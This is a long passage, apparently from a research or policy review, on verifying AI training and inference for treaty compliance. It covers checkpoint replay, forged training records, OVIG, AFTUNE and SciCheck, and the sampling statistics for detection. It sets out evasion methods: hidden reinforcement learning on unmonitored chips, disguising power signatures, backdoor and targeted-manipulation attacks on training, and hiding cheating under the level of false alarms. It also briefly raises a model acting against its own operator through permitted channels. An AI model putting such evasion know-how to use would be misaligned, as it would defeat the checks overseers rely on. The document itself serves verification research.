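The spacing of the checkpoints determines the cost. If a run has *T* steps, a checkpoint takes up *C* bytes and the prover saves one every *k* steps, then:

*storage = (T ÷ k) × C*

*work per challenge = k steps*

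Suppose the model with 100 billion weights trains for 100,000 steps, and each step takes 10 seconds on 10,000 chips. The verifier has 100 similar chips, so it needs at least 1,000 seconds to replay each step, and it can replay 1 percent of the run. The prover has falsified 10,000 consecutive steps.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Time to replay one segment | Segments checked | Chance of catching the false steps |
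|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 TB | 12 days | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,200 TB | 28 hours | 10 | 65% |
| 10 | 12,000 TB | 3 hours | 100 | Over 99.9% |

The verifier does the same amount of work in every row, but closer checkpoints let it spread that work over more parts of the run. Closer checkpoints do not help it catch a very short fraud. If the prover falsifies a single step, a verifier that replays 1 percent of the run has a 1 percent chance of finding it, whatever the spacing.

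A prover that can repeat its training exactly can have closely spaced checkpoints without storing them all. It hashes the state every 10 steps but saves only every hundredth hashed state, which takes 120 terabytes instead of 12,000. When the verifier challenges a segment, the prover rebuilds the missing checkpoint by rerunning training from the last checkpoint saved before that segment, and the hash shows whether the rebuilt state matches the original. *Trusting What You Cannot See* includes a version of this method and notes that it requires fully repeatable calculations on consistent hardware and software, since one different bit would change the hash.

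Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, save space in another way. The trainer commits to the checkpoints from one pass through the data, learns which segments of that pass the verifier wants to check, and deletes the rest before continuing. They calculate that this cuts peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier has announced a fixed number of checks, the trainer can cheat freely once the verifier has chosen the last one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the verifier decide independently whether to check each segment, so that the trainer learns nothing about later choices from earlier ones.

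### How proof-of-learning failed

Jia and colleagues designed segment replay to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief may have the finished weights but not the record of the training that produced them. The real owner can present that record, which Jia and colleagues call a proof-of-learning.

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the verifier accepts a segment if the replayed weights are within a set distance of the recorded ones. This limit has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. In their tests, saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, was frequent enough for such a limit to exist. To save computation, the verifier replays only the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expected forged records to contain large jumps. They argued that forging a record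 would take at least as much computation as training the model.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) soon disputed this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They reviewed an earlier attack and found it worked only with lenient settings, such as a limit that let the weights differ by 10 percent after 100 steps. They then produced forged records that passed under a range of settings, using a fraction of the computation the earlier attack needed. Several of these researchers, including Jia, had worked on the original scheme.

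Fang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the rule for choosing segments. The forger knew that the verifier would check the largest changes, so it could influence which segments were checked. Choosing segments at random after the commitments solves this problem. The distance limit is harder to fix because nobody has an exact model of how rounding noise affects training. Without one, the verifier cannot set a limit that accepts all honest segments and provably rejects all false ones. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would first require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

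In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi and colleagues studied how a company could prove that it had removed someone's data from a model. They found that an owner can sometimes replace the examples in a training record with different ones that change the weights in almost the same way. The same checkpoints then seem to show both that the model trained on a person's data and that it did not. In arms-control verification, a developer could likewise train on forbidden data and present a harmless dataset.

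Later measurements made this attack look weaker. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated honest training steps on the same and on different hardware, using four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. They compared the errors between these honest runs with the errors left by published methods for swapping data. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who first measures the honest errors and then sets a tight limit would catch them. This result covers only known methods and small models.

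Suliman and colleagues also describe a stricter position from Baluta and colleagues, who argue that a verifier should accept no error at all and proved that the existing methods cannot produce a forgery that matches exactly. Suliman and colleagues consider this standard unrealistic wherever the verifier lacks the original hardware and software. But they suspect that finding a different valid batch with exactly the same effect on the weights may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models. If so, an untrusted copy of the prover's system, or an emulator that reproduces its rounding, would remove the room for forgery that the distance limit creates.

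### Proving which data went in

A scheme for settling ownership works if forging a record costs more than training the model. A treaty needs a stricter standard, because a government that has trained a forbidden model might be willing to pay twice the training cost to hide it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore defines a goal called proof of training data. The verifier should accept the true dataset and reject any false one, even if the prover spends far more on the forgery than on the training.

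They first make it difficult to invent a dataset that fits a finished model. The prover has to derive its random seed from the data:

*s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)*

Here *H* is a public hash function, *d₁* to *dₙ* are the training examples, and *r* is a short number that lets the prover run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the prover later changes one letter in one example, the seed and the order change, so the recorded checkpoints no longer match a replay. The prover also cannot design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction at a certain step, because it has to fix the data before it knows the weights at that step.

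The second tool is a test that takes little compute, so the verifier can run it on every segment. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with a memorization score, which is the average loss on unseen examples minus the loss on the training example. If the average loss is 3.20 on unseen text and the loss on a training example is 3.05, that example's score is 0.15. For each segment's data, the average score peaks at the checkpoint right after the segment and then slowly declines. The score doesn't peak at a made-up checkpoint that never trained on the data.

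Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, and in published checkpoints of the Pythia language models with up to 1 billion weights. The pattern became clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. The verifier needs to test only about 1 percent of the examples in each segment, so the new tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation used for the original training.

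These tests work well against records spliced together from different runs. Suppose a prover trains a model on forbidden data, then presents the first nine checkpoints of a harmless run followed by the later checkpoints of the forbidden one. The weights jump at the splice, and the verifier can replay that segment. It can also check the later checkpoints for traces of the earlier data. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, those traces disappeared abruptly at the splice. Filling the gap with averages of the two models hid the jump in the weights, but the averaged checkpoints showed no sign of training on the data claimed for them.

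Replay can reveal extra data that the prover never declared, which memorization tests cannot do because the verifier does not have those examples to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent of computer code to a segment of web text, the replayed weights were measurably farther from the recorded ones than when all the data was declared. If the prover adds data throughout the run, replaying a few random segments is enough to expose it. If the prover adds a lot of data to only a few segments, the weights change unusually much in those segments, so the verifier knows which ones to replay. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and such an addition is enough to plant a backdoor.

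The seed also has to exist before training starts. This rules out reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training text during the run. A record of such a run would have to include the generated answers, and the verifier could then check some of them as inference claims.

### Comparing gradients across different chips

A verifier that has to use a different chip can still choose what to compare. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *OVIG* that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure. Training software often caps or rescales a gradient before changing the weights, which can shrink an attack's effect on them. A single distance can also hide a large change to a few weights among millions of tiny rounding differences.

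Their method, OVIG, replays a segment and then computes two gradients on the same batch, one from the replayed weights and one from the weights the prover claimed. It sorts the differences between them by size. The median difference has to stay below one limit, the 90th percentile below a higher one, and so on for the other percentiles. Su and colleagues set these limits by running honest training on ten GPU types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and multiplying the largest differences they recorded by three as a safety margin.

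The tests of OVIG covered Qwen3-4B, BERT-large (an older language model), ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without the safety factor, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of 3,000 honest steps. With the factor, limits calibrated on one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest segments when used on another. OVIG caught every instance of four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating in lower precision than declared, and altering the input data.

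In the hardest test, the provider knew the limits and pushed the model toward chosen wrong answers as strongly as those limits allowed. This changed 86 percent of the targeted answers on Qwen3-4B without any check and none under OVIG, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. The older test, based on the distance between weights, stopped the attack on Qwen3-4B when the verifier compared every step, but let 13 percent of targets through at a spacing of 100 steps and all of them at 2,000. On ResNet-152, it let 60 percent through even at a spacing of one step. In a related experiment, all ten attacks on a ResNet succeeded and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points, so ordinary quality tests would not have raised suspicion.

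Saving checkpoints less often greatly reduces storage. Su and colleagues modeled a run of a million steps that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. Saving a checkpoint at every step would take about 100 terabytes, and saving one every 2,000 steps would take about 50 gigabytes. Replaying a random 5 percent of the run with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart added 14.3 percent to the total computation. The run used a simple optimizer without running averages. Adam keeps two for each trained weight, which would roughly triple the storage.

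OVIG's security is based on measurements, so a prover might find a deviation that nobody tested. It also does not cover attacks on the optimizer state. OVIG was designed for a commercial market, where a provider pays a deposit and loses it if a majority of an honest committee rejects the work. Losing a few hundred dollars would not deter a government. Because OVIG deliberately accepts differences between chips, it cannot detect changes that affect only the rounding.

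### Fitting the replay into a small trusted processor

A training step may need far more memory than a trusted device has. *Trusting What You Cannot See* addresses this with AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. During training, the company hashes and stores the intermediate results that pass forward across each block's edges and the gradients that pass back. A secure enclave on an ordinary processor can later recompute any block from these stored values without loading the whole model.

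The enclave first checks that the stored numbers match the hashes exactly. It then recomputes the block and accepts small differences, because the original ran on a GPU. Neighboring blocks share an edge, so a company that falsifies one block has to make its output fit the next.

The experiments covered the language models Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B and two image models. Training Qwen3-14B took 11 to 28 percent longer than normal, depending on block size, and the enclave took 30 seconds to two minutes per block. Even in BF16, planting a backdoor in the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, unlike in the paper's inference tests.

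The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. By the paper's calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, checking a random 5 percent of blocks would have an 87 percent chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the company tampered with a fifth of the weights in a single step, checking 30 percent of the blocks would catch it only about half the time.

Storage is AFTUNE's main weakness at larger scales. Saving fewer checkpoints does not reduce the intermediate results, which the company has to keep for every step. With Qwen3-14B, the records for 2,048 training examples took at least 179 gigabytes. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. The verifier must also trust the maker of the enclave, so AFTUNE suits customers better than rival states.

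### Whether a run only has to look genuine

Replay would be unnecessary if the verifier could recognize honest training from its statistics. Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea together with replay in SciCheck. The trainer reports more than a dozen statistics for each batch, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The verifier trains its own model under the same rules and uses it to train a detector to recognize honest training. The verifier also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

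One statistic measures how much the numbers in a gradient point in the same direction. If a cheater reverses the sign of a share *s* of them, this statistic falls to about (1 − 2*s*)² of its honest value. Reversing 10 percent of the signs leaves 64 percent of that value, and reversing 30 percent leaves 16 percent. The detector reliably caught the 30 percent reversal but mostly missed the 10 percent one.

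Nguyen and colleagues simulated a trainer who stopped early and filled in the missing statistics with slightly altered copies of real ones. When they compared a random invented run with a random honest one, none of their detectors picked out the invented run more than 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Replay accounted for nearly all the useful detections. It caught every run with reversed gradients or falsified data, because these changes affected every segment. A partly invented run passes if all ten replayed segments are real, which has a probability of about (1 − *s*)¹⁰ when a share *s* of the run is invented. When a tenth of the run was invented, 31 to 47 percent of such runs passed, and when half was invented, none did. By the same formula, the verifier would need to replay 29 segments to catch at least 95 percent of runs with a tenth invented.

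The models in these tests had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. SciCheck also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, because the verifier has to train its own model. For one type of image model, the GPU's results varied so much that the tolerance in some tests reached 84 percent of the distance the weights moved during a segment. One segment passed although the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

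| System | What it compares | What it tolerates | What it caught in tests | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues (OVIG) | Gradients after a replayed segment | Three times the largest differences among honest chips | All tested shortcuts and targeted manipulation | Qwen3-4B, with only part of the weights in training |
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* (AFTUNE) | Results of a few layers over a few steps | Rounding differences between a GPU and a processor | Planted backdoors in the checked blocks | Qwen3-14B |
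| Nguyen and colleagues (SciCheck) | Weights after a replayed segment, and statistics for the whole run | Ten times the largest error in the verifier's own replays | All reversed gradients and falsified data, and most invented runs | About 500,000 weights |

### Keeping the whole software stack repeatable

All three systems accept approximate matches when recomputing training. Their experiments and earlier ones partly support an objection raised against Cankaya's design, that exact replay depends on the whole software stack and can break with any update. Jia and colleagues' runs were not repeatable even with PyTorch's setting for repeatability, the results of the GPU's image operations varied in SciCheck, and one of the image models in the AFTUNE tests used operations whose results can vary.

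A common reply is that large developers already favor deterministic training because it helps them diagnose problems. A developer that can repeat a step exactly can tell whether a sudden rise in the loss came from the data, a software bug or a faulty chip. DeepSeek, a leading developer, considered this worth the effort of writing kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, but other developers may not do the same.

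Updates are the easier part of the objection to answer, because a replay covers only one segment and the software has to stay the same only for that long. If the developer saves a checkpoint whenever it installs an update and archives the old version, the verifier can replay each segment with the software that produced it. The developer can also replay a few of its own segments soon after they finish, so that it discovers a broken setup within days rather than months later, when a mismatch would look like cheating.

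The kernels are a more serious obstacle, because the developer has to choose repeatable ones before the run begins. Nobody can recover the order of atomic additions after a run finishes, so a verifier can only approximately check a run that used non-repeatable kernels. Where only a few operations vary, AFTUNE partly solves this by putting the layers that contain them in separate blocks and saving their state more often, so that the rest of the model can still be rebuilt exactly.

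A developer with fully deterministic training has shown only that its own cluster can repeat the work. A verifier needs a second device to produce the same bits, and none of the experiments described here achieved this for a segment of frontier-scale training. Srivastava and colleagues trained identical models on different GPUs, but the models were small. The RepOps library is limited to a single GPU, and Cankaya's emulator does not cover the backward pass. The larger tests, on models with 4 and 14 billion weights, all allowed for rounding differences.

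A developer could test exact replay without waiting for a treaty or a trusted chip. It could rerun one segment of a large training run on a separate cluster, using the same type of GPU and the archived software, then compare the hashes of the final weights and optimizer state. A match would show that a computation spread across thousands of chips can be reproduced exactly on other hardware of the same type. If the hashes differed, the developer could compare intermediate results to find the first operation that diverged and replace its kernel before the next run.

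## What a series of successful replays establishes

A matching replay shows that one record is true. If the verifier picks records at random, a series of matching replays also gives strong evidence about the millions of records it never replayed. The replays give no evidence about any work the prover left out of the records.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share *p* of the prover's records is false and the verifier picks one record at random. The chance that it picks a true one is 1 − *p*. If there are far more records than checks, the odds are practically the same at every pick, so the chance that *k* checks all land on true records is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

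*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, the chance that 3,000 random checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of records does not affect this chance, so 3,000 checks work as well for a large data center as for a small one. If a small fraction *p* of the records is false, a 95 percent chance of catching at least one takes about 3 ÷ *p* checks.

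Cankaya's working paper gives the results for several sample sizes. The last column below applies them to his example of a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day.

| Checks, all passed | Largest false share still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% | False requests a day at that largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% | 500 million |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% | 170 million |
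| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% | 51 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 99.995% | 5 million |

The guarantee limits only the share of claimed work that is false. With the same 3,000 checks, a data center ten times as large can hide ten times as many false requests. If an agreement forbids any secret project above a fixed size, the number of checks has to grow with the data center.

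The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes it only with probability *q*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *pq*)ᵏ. For example, if a hidden fifth request changed the rounding in only half the batches it joined, the verifier would need about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000.

The checks must also be independent. In his paper on bit-exact verification, Cankaya samples 50 batches of 64 requests, counts them as 3,200 checks and calculates a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false request if 0.1 percent are false. That figure holds if the false requests are scattered at random. But one hidden request makes the declared batch size wrong for every request in its batch. If 0.1 percent of batches contain a hidden request, a sample of 50 batches has about a 5 percent chance of including one.

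The verifier can avoid this problem by drawing its 3,200 requests from different batches. With an emulator, this should take no extra computation, because the emulator can leave out the other requests in each batch.

### What the checks cost

A pass through a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Cankaya assumes 6,000 tokens per request and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Replaying 3,200 requests then takes:

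*2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations*

Spread over a day, this is 44 trillion operations per second. Cankaya assumes that a server CPU with a peak speed of 27 trillion operations per second reaches 60 percent of that, and concludes that 3 CPUs would be enough. For a pessimistic case of 32,000 requests with 100,000 tokens each, he estimates that 275 CPUs would be needed. He seems to have assumed peak speed here. At 60 percent, the number would be about 460.

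Cankaya adds that emulating the GPU's order of addition would multiply these numbers by at least ten, to about 30 to 4,600 CPUs. The upper end is probably too low, because his formula omits the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. At 100,000 tokens, that part can exceed the rest of the calculation. But even several thousand CPUs would be a modest addition to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, and the lower estimate already gives a useful guarantee.

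### Why each computation needs a size limit

Plan A's critic used the same mathematics to estimate how many false computations a cheater could run before being caught. Suppose the replay machines have 1 percent of the data center's computing power, and replaying a computation takes ten times as much computing as running it the first time. The verifier can then replay one computation in a thousand, so a cheater can expect to run about a thousand false ones before the verifier catches one. There is a 37 percent chance that the verifier misses all of the first thousand and a 5 percent chance that it misses all of the first 3,000.

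The harm depends on how large each computation is. A thousand false answers of 6,000 tokens each, from a model with 100 billion weights, take about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly eight million times fewer than the 10²⁵-operation training run that Shavit wanted to catch. If each computation could take 10²² operations, a thousand of them would be enough for the whole run. If the prover could declare the whole run as a single computation, the verifier would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it.

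The critic therefore made the estimate conditional on an agreement that limits the computing power used by each computation. The verifier can't enforce this limit through the records alone, because a false record may understate what the chips did. It also needs physical limits, for instance on how many chips can work together and for how long.

### Four conclusions from a match

A verifier might draw any of four conclusions from a series of matches:

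- **Faithfulness:** the output follows from the declared program and input.
- **Uniqueness:** no cheaper computation could have produced the same record.
- **Completeness:** the prover ran nothing that it did not declare.
- **Compliance:** the agreement permits the work that the prover declared.

Replay tests faithfulness directly. If a provider claims that its large model gave a certain answer to request 7, and an exact replay on an honest device gives the same answer, the claim *f(x) = y* is true. But like 7 × 13 = 91, it is true no matter who did the calculation or when. *Seal, Then Sample* similarly points out that a cryptographic proof of what a standardized version of the program outputs is not evidence that the original GPU run took place.

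A successful replay does not show that the provider ran the logged computation if another one that takes less compute gives the same result. Suppose a customer asks whether 91 is a prime number. The large model and a much smaller one would both answer "No", so the provider could run the small model, log the large one and pass every replay. To prevent this, the record must include something that only the large model produces, such as the hash of a late intermediate result.

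That hash does not stop a provider from reusing old work. If a thousand customers send the same question with the same settings, the provider can compute the answer once and log a thousand runs. Every replay will match, and the chips will be free to do other work in the time saved. Cankaya's working paper suggests that the provider combine each intermediate result with fresh random numbers from the verifier. This would show that the provider had the result at that moment, but the result could be a stored copy. A fresh random seed for each request would work better when the model picks words partly at random, because a stored answer would rarely match what the new seed produces.

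Successful replays don't show that the log is complete, because a job that was never logged is never replayed. Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps to show that nothing undeclared ran on the monitored cluster. Their proposal does not cover whether the declared work was allowed, or how to find chips in places the verifier doesn't know about. A reader of Cankaya's working paper pointed out that the scheme therefore depends on reliable tracking of chips, and Cankaya agreed.

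Replay can still help with completeness by showing how much of the hardware the declared work needs. If the replayed requests account for nearly all of a data center's capacity, there is little room for undeclared work. But decode is limited by memory speed and typically leaves more than half of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused.

A power meter can also miss hidden computing, because the energy used per operation varies. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a verifier who knows only the power draw and the declared number format may be unable to rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and measure its energy use, this falls to 0.34 times. That figure assumes that the verifier's and prover's hardware differ only slightly in energy use, but nobody has measured the difference. Further restrictions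 on what the hidden work could be lower the limit to 0.059 times, which would still leave a 200,000-GPU data center room for hidden work equal to nearly 12,000 GPUs.

Hidden work also needs memory. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it under a time limit. A machine that had kept space for something else could not answer in time. He estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. A first test by Amodo Design took about 24 hours for one rack and, according to Plan A's critic's interpretation of the results, left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

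Successful replays don't establish compliance, which depends on what the agreement says. A prover might truthfully log every step of training a model that a treaty forbids, and all the replays would match. The records would be excellent evidence of the violation, but somebody would have to compare them with the treaty's rules to detect it.

An approved model can still help a customer with forbidden work, so a list of approved models does not establish that the work was permitted. Cankaya proposes inspector agents, AI programs that would read the challenged records inside the replay site. A reader of his working paper raised the case of an honest prover whose own model acts against the prover's interests. Such a model could act through permitted channels, so its records would replay perfectly. Deterrence might not work either, because the prospect of being caught later may not change the model's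 behavior.

### Telling training from inference

Plan A would at first allow only inference on monitored chips, so the verifier has to recognize training. If the verifier owns the replay device, it can read the program, but Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it does something like training. Plan A's critic suggests accepting only programs written in a restricted form, such as a fixed sequence of operations of limited length, or tolerating some false alarms.

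Plan A's list of approved programs avoids this problem, but inference with an approved program can still be part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks through ordinary inference, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that produces and scores attempts on the monitored 95 percent of its computing power and secretly updates the weights on the other 5 percent.

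Every replay of the monitored work would match, and the attempts would leave the data center as normal text. A list of approved weights would hinder this, because the monitored servers could not switch to the updated model and the developer would have to train secretly on an older model's attempts. A Plan A contributor worried that the developer might instead send in new weights, or small changes to them, disguised as input. This would be easiest where the service accepts video, since the limits on incoming data would have to be high.

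The distinction between training and inference may matter less in the future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the focus on training reflects an assumption that models acquire dangerous abilities mainly during training. Models now gain more from extra computing during inference, and fine-tuning has become more powerful. As training and inference grow more alike, they will also be harder to tell apart with instruments.

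### Signs of training outside the program

A verifier can also look for training without reading any program. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that GPUs already report, such as power draw. Its classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest disguised workloads. The paper argues that energy is the most reliable sign, because a cheater can move training's energy use around but cannot avoid it. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, because the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass.

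The critic of Plan A objects that a prover who controls the chips can falsify what they report. Measuring power from outside would prevent that, but the prover can also change the power draw itself. The critic had an AI model write a training program whose power use, plotted over time, traced the outline of a reclining man. The program split its matrix multiplications into blocks that drew between 100 and 250 watts and scheduled them to fit the outline. All the calculations were real training. This defeats a test for a particular shape in the power curve, but not a comparison of total energy with the number of tokens the prover declared.

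*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from the rhythm of a datacentre's power draw. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips work through each step together, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with the steps. The rhythm drifts, and the method uses a standard algorithm to find its most likely path over time. On simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

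They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, this disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 percent. The detection method can't detect reinforcement learning of the kind described above if the synchronized updates happen in another building.

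### Limiting the size of each unit of work

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a test that does not require the verifier to read the program. They call a workload compartmentalized if it consists of small, separate units. As Plan A's critic summarizes the definition, the data center's traffic has to divide into pairs of inputs *xᵢ* and outputs *yᵢ* that meet three limits:

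- *xᵢ* is no larger than *a* bytes.
- *yᵢ* is no larger than *b* bytes.
- Computing *yᵢ* from *xᵢ* takes no more than *c* operations.

The prover fixes the program and the weights in advance, and each output must then be reproducible from these and its own small input. Inference naturally works this way. One of the proposers replied to the critic that an input of a million tokens is only about 2 megabytes. Reproducing the final weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens, which is little by current standards, would require a million times as much input.

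A cheater could try to split the training into steps that each use no more data than a normal request. But each step would need the weights and optimizer state from the previous step as input, because the prover did not fix them in advance. For a large current model, these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of a million-token prompt.

The limits also solve the problem of oversized computations. With *c* in place, a prover who submits a thousand false units without being caught can gain only a limited amount from them. The verifier can check the limits using hashes and a replay on the prover's own hardware, so the weights and the customers' text stay with the prover. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass their protocols while doing a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to evade the protocols.

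Plan A's critic found the proposal promising but had not worked out whether it succeeds, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Video services need far more input and output than text services, and limits generous enough for them leave more room for training data. Developers can also compress what they send. Covenant-72B was trained across separate groups of machines, which exchanged updates compressed 146-fold, and only every 30 steps. The critic estimated that this method would make training about ten times slower under a strict bandwidth limit, a much smaller slowdown than the size comparison suggests.

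Reinforcement learning remains the most serious gap. Each attempt at a task is small enough to fit within the limits, and the weight updates happen elsewhere. The argument by Reuter and colleagues covers a frontier training run inside the monitored data center. It is weaker for a run that makes its attempts in the data center and does everything else on a small hidden cluster. Fine-tuning a smaller model might also fit within limits that would stop a frontier run.

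Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea but does not use replay. The operator would divide its GPUs into groups just large enough to serve a current frontier model, and a device would limit each group's connection to 1 gigabit per second. A router would send every request to a random group, so the groups could not easily pass work to one another. The verifier would never see the weights or the traffic, and the software would not need to be repeatable.

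Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long. One reason is that the training state would fill the fast memory of at least 36 groups. The multiple also depends on the connection limit, and would be only 35 at 10 gigabits per second. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, not a test, and the company has not built the system yet. Lucid Computing acknowledges that replay could give stronger guarantees, especially against new training methods and smaller models.

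Slowing training by a factor of 350 may be enough. Plan A's critic points out that slowing training on monitored chips is useful only until unmonitored chips become the easier route. If 0.1 percent of the world's computing power escapes monitoring, the optimistic end of the forecasters' range, slowing training by more than a factor of 1,000 adds little. If 1.5 percent escapes, that limit drops to a factor of about 67.

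### When a replay does not match

The sampling formula's assumption that one failed replay is enough to expose a cheater holds only if honest replays never fail. If a fifth of honest replays failed, as in *Seal, Then Sample*, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 600 false alarms, and a few real ones would be hard to tell apart from them.

Even rare honest errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose they cause a mismatch in one check in 10,000, and a verifier makes 90,000 checks a month. The verifier will see about 9 mismatches a month from an honest prover, and about 18 from a prover who falsifies 0.01 percent of its records. If it starts an investigation at 15 mismatches, it will wrongly suspect the honest prover in about 4 percent of months and miss the cheater in about 21 percent. If there were no honest errors, a single mismatch would prove cheating, and the verifier would have a 95 percent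 chance of catching the same cheater within ten days.

Two readers of Cankaya's working paper made this their main objection. One expected the inspector agents to raise so many false alarms that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to disregard them. The other added that a cheater would not need to avoid the samples, because it could keep its violations within the normal level of noise and wait for the verifier to learn from the false alarms to ignore anomalies.

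Cankaya relies on advance testing and an agreed investigation procedure. The procedure would have stages, each disclosing more than the last, and has to end with a finding of either technical error or malice. He cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. He does not say what the stages should be, because he considers this partly a political question.

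The second reader rejected that division because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any investigation can conclude, whoever runs it. This reader could see how engineers might solve the system's other problems, but not this one, and expected audits of finished models to be the most ambiguous. Cankaya would rely on those audits until verified training is ready.

The objection is convincing for inspector agents, which have to judge what a text means. It is weaker for exact replay, because investigators can repeat the calculation. If the mismatch disappears on a second run, the fault was in the replay. If it remains on several independent devices, the original record is wrong, and investigators can look for settings that reproduce it. A match at a batch size of five could still come from a logging error, but repeated errors that always favor the prover would be hard to explain as chance.

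Some mismatches will still have no explanation. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in the original run, or the prover may have run a different program that no setting reproduces. The two sides could agree on a maximum rate for unexplained mismatches and treat anything above it as a violation, whatever the cause. A prover could then cheat on at most that share of records without exceeding the limit. At one record in 10,000, this would be 1.7 million requests a day in the fleet of 200,000 GPUs.

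Such a limit works for stolen computing time, where a small amount does little harm. It doesn't work for rules that a single request can break, such as a ban on using a model to design a weapon. For those, every alarm needs its own investigation. Another reader of the working paper accepts this and proposes using cheap, coarse detectors only as an early warning. A result of "potentially training" would trigger an inspection without accusing anyone. The number of inspections would then depend on the false-alarm rate. A detector like that of Kimpson and colleagues, set to a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute observation, would trigger about three inspections a day at every honest data center. Judging a whole day's data at a rate of 0.1 percent would reduce this to about one inspection every three years.
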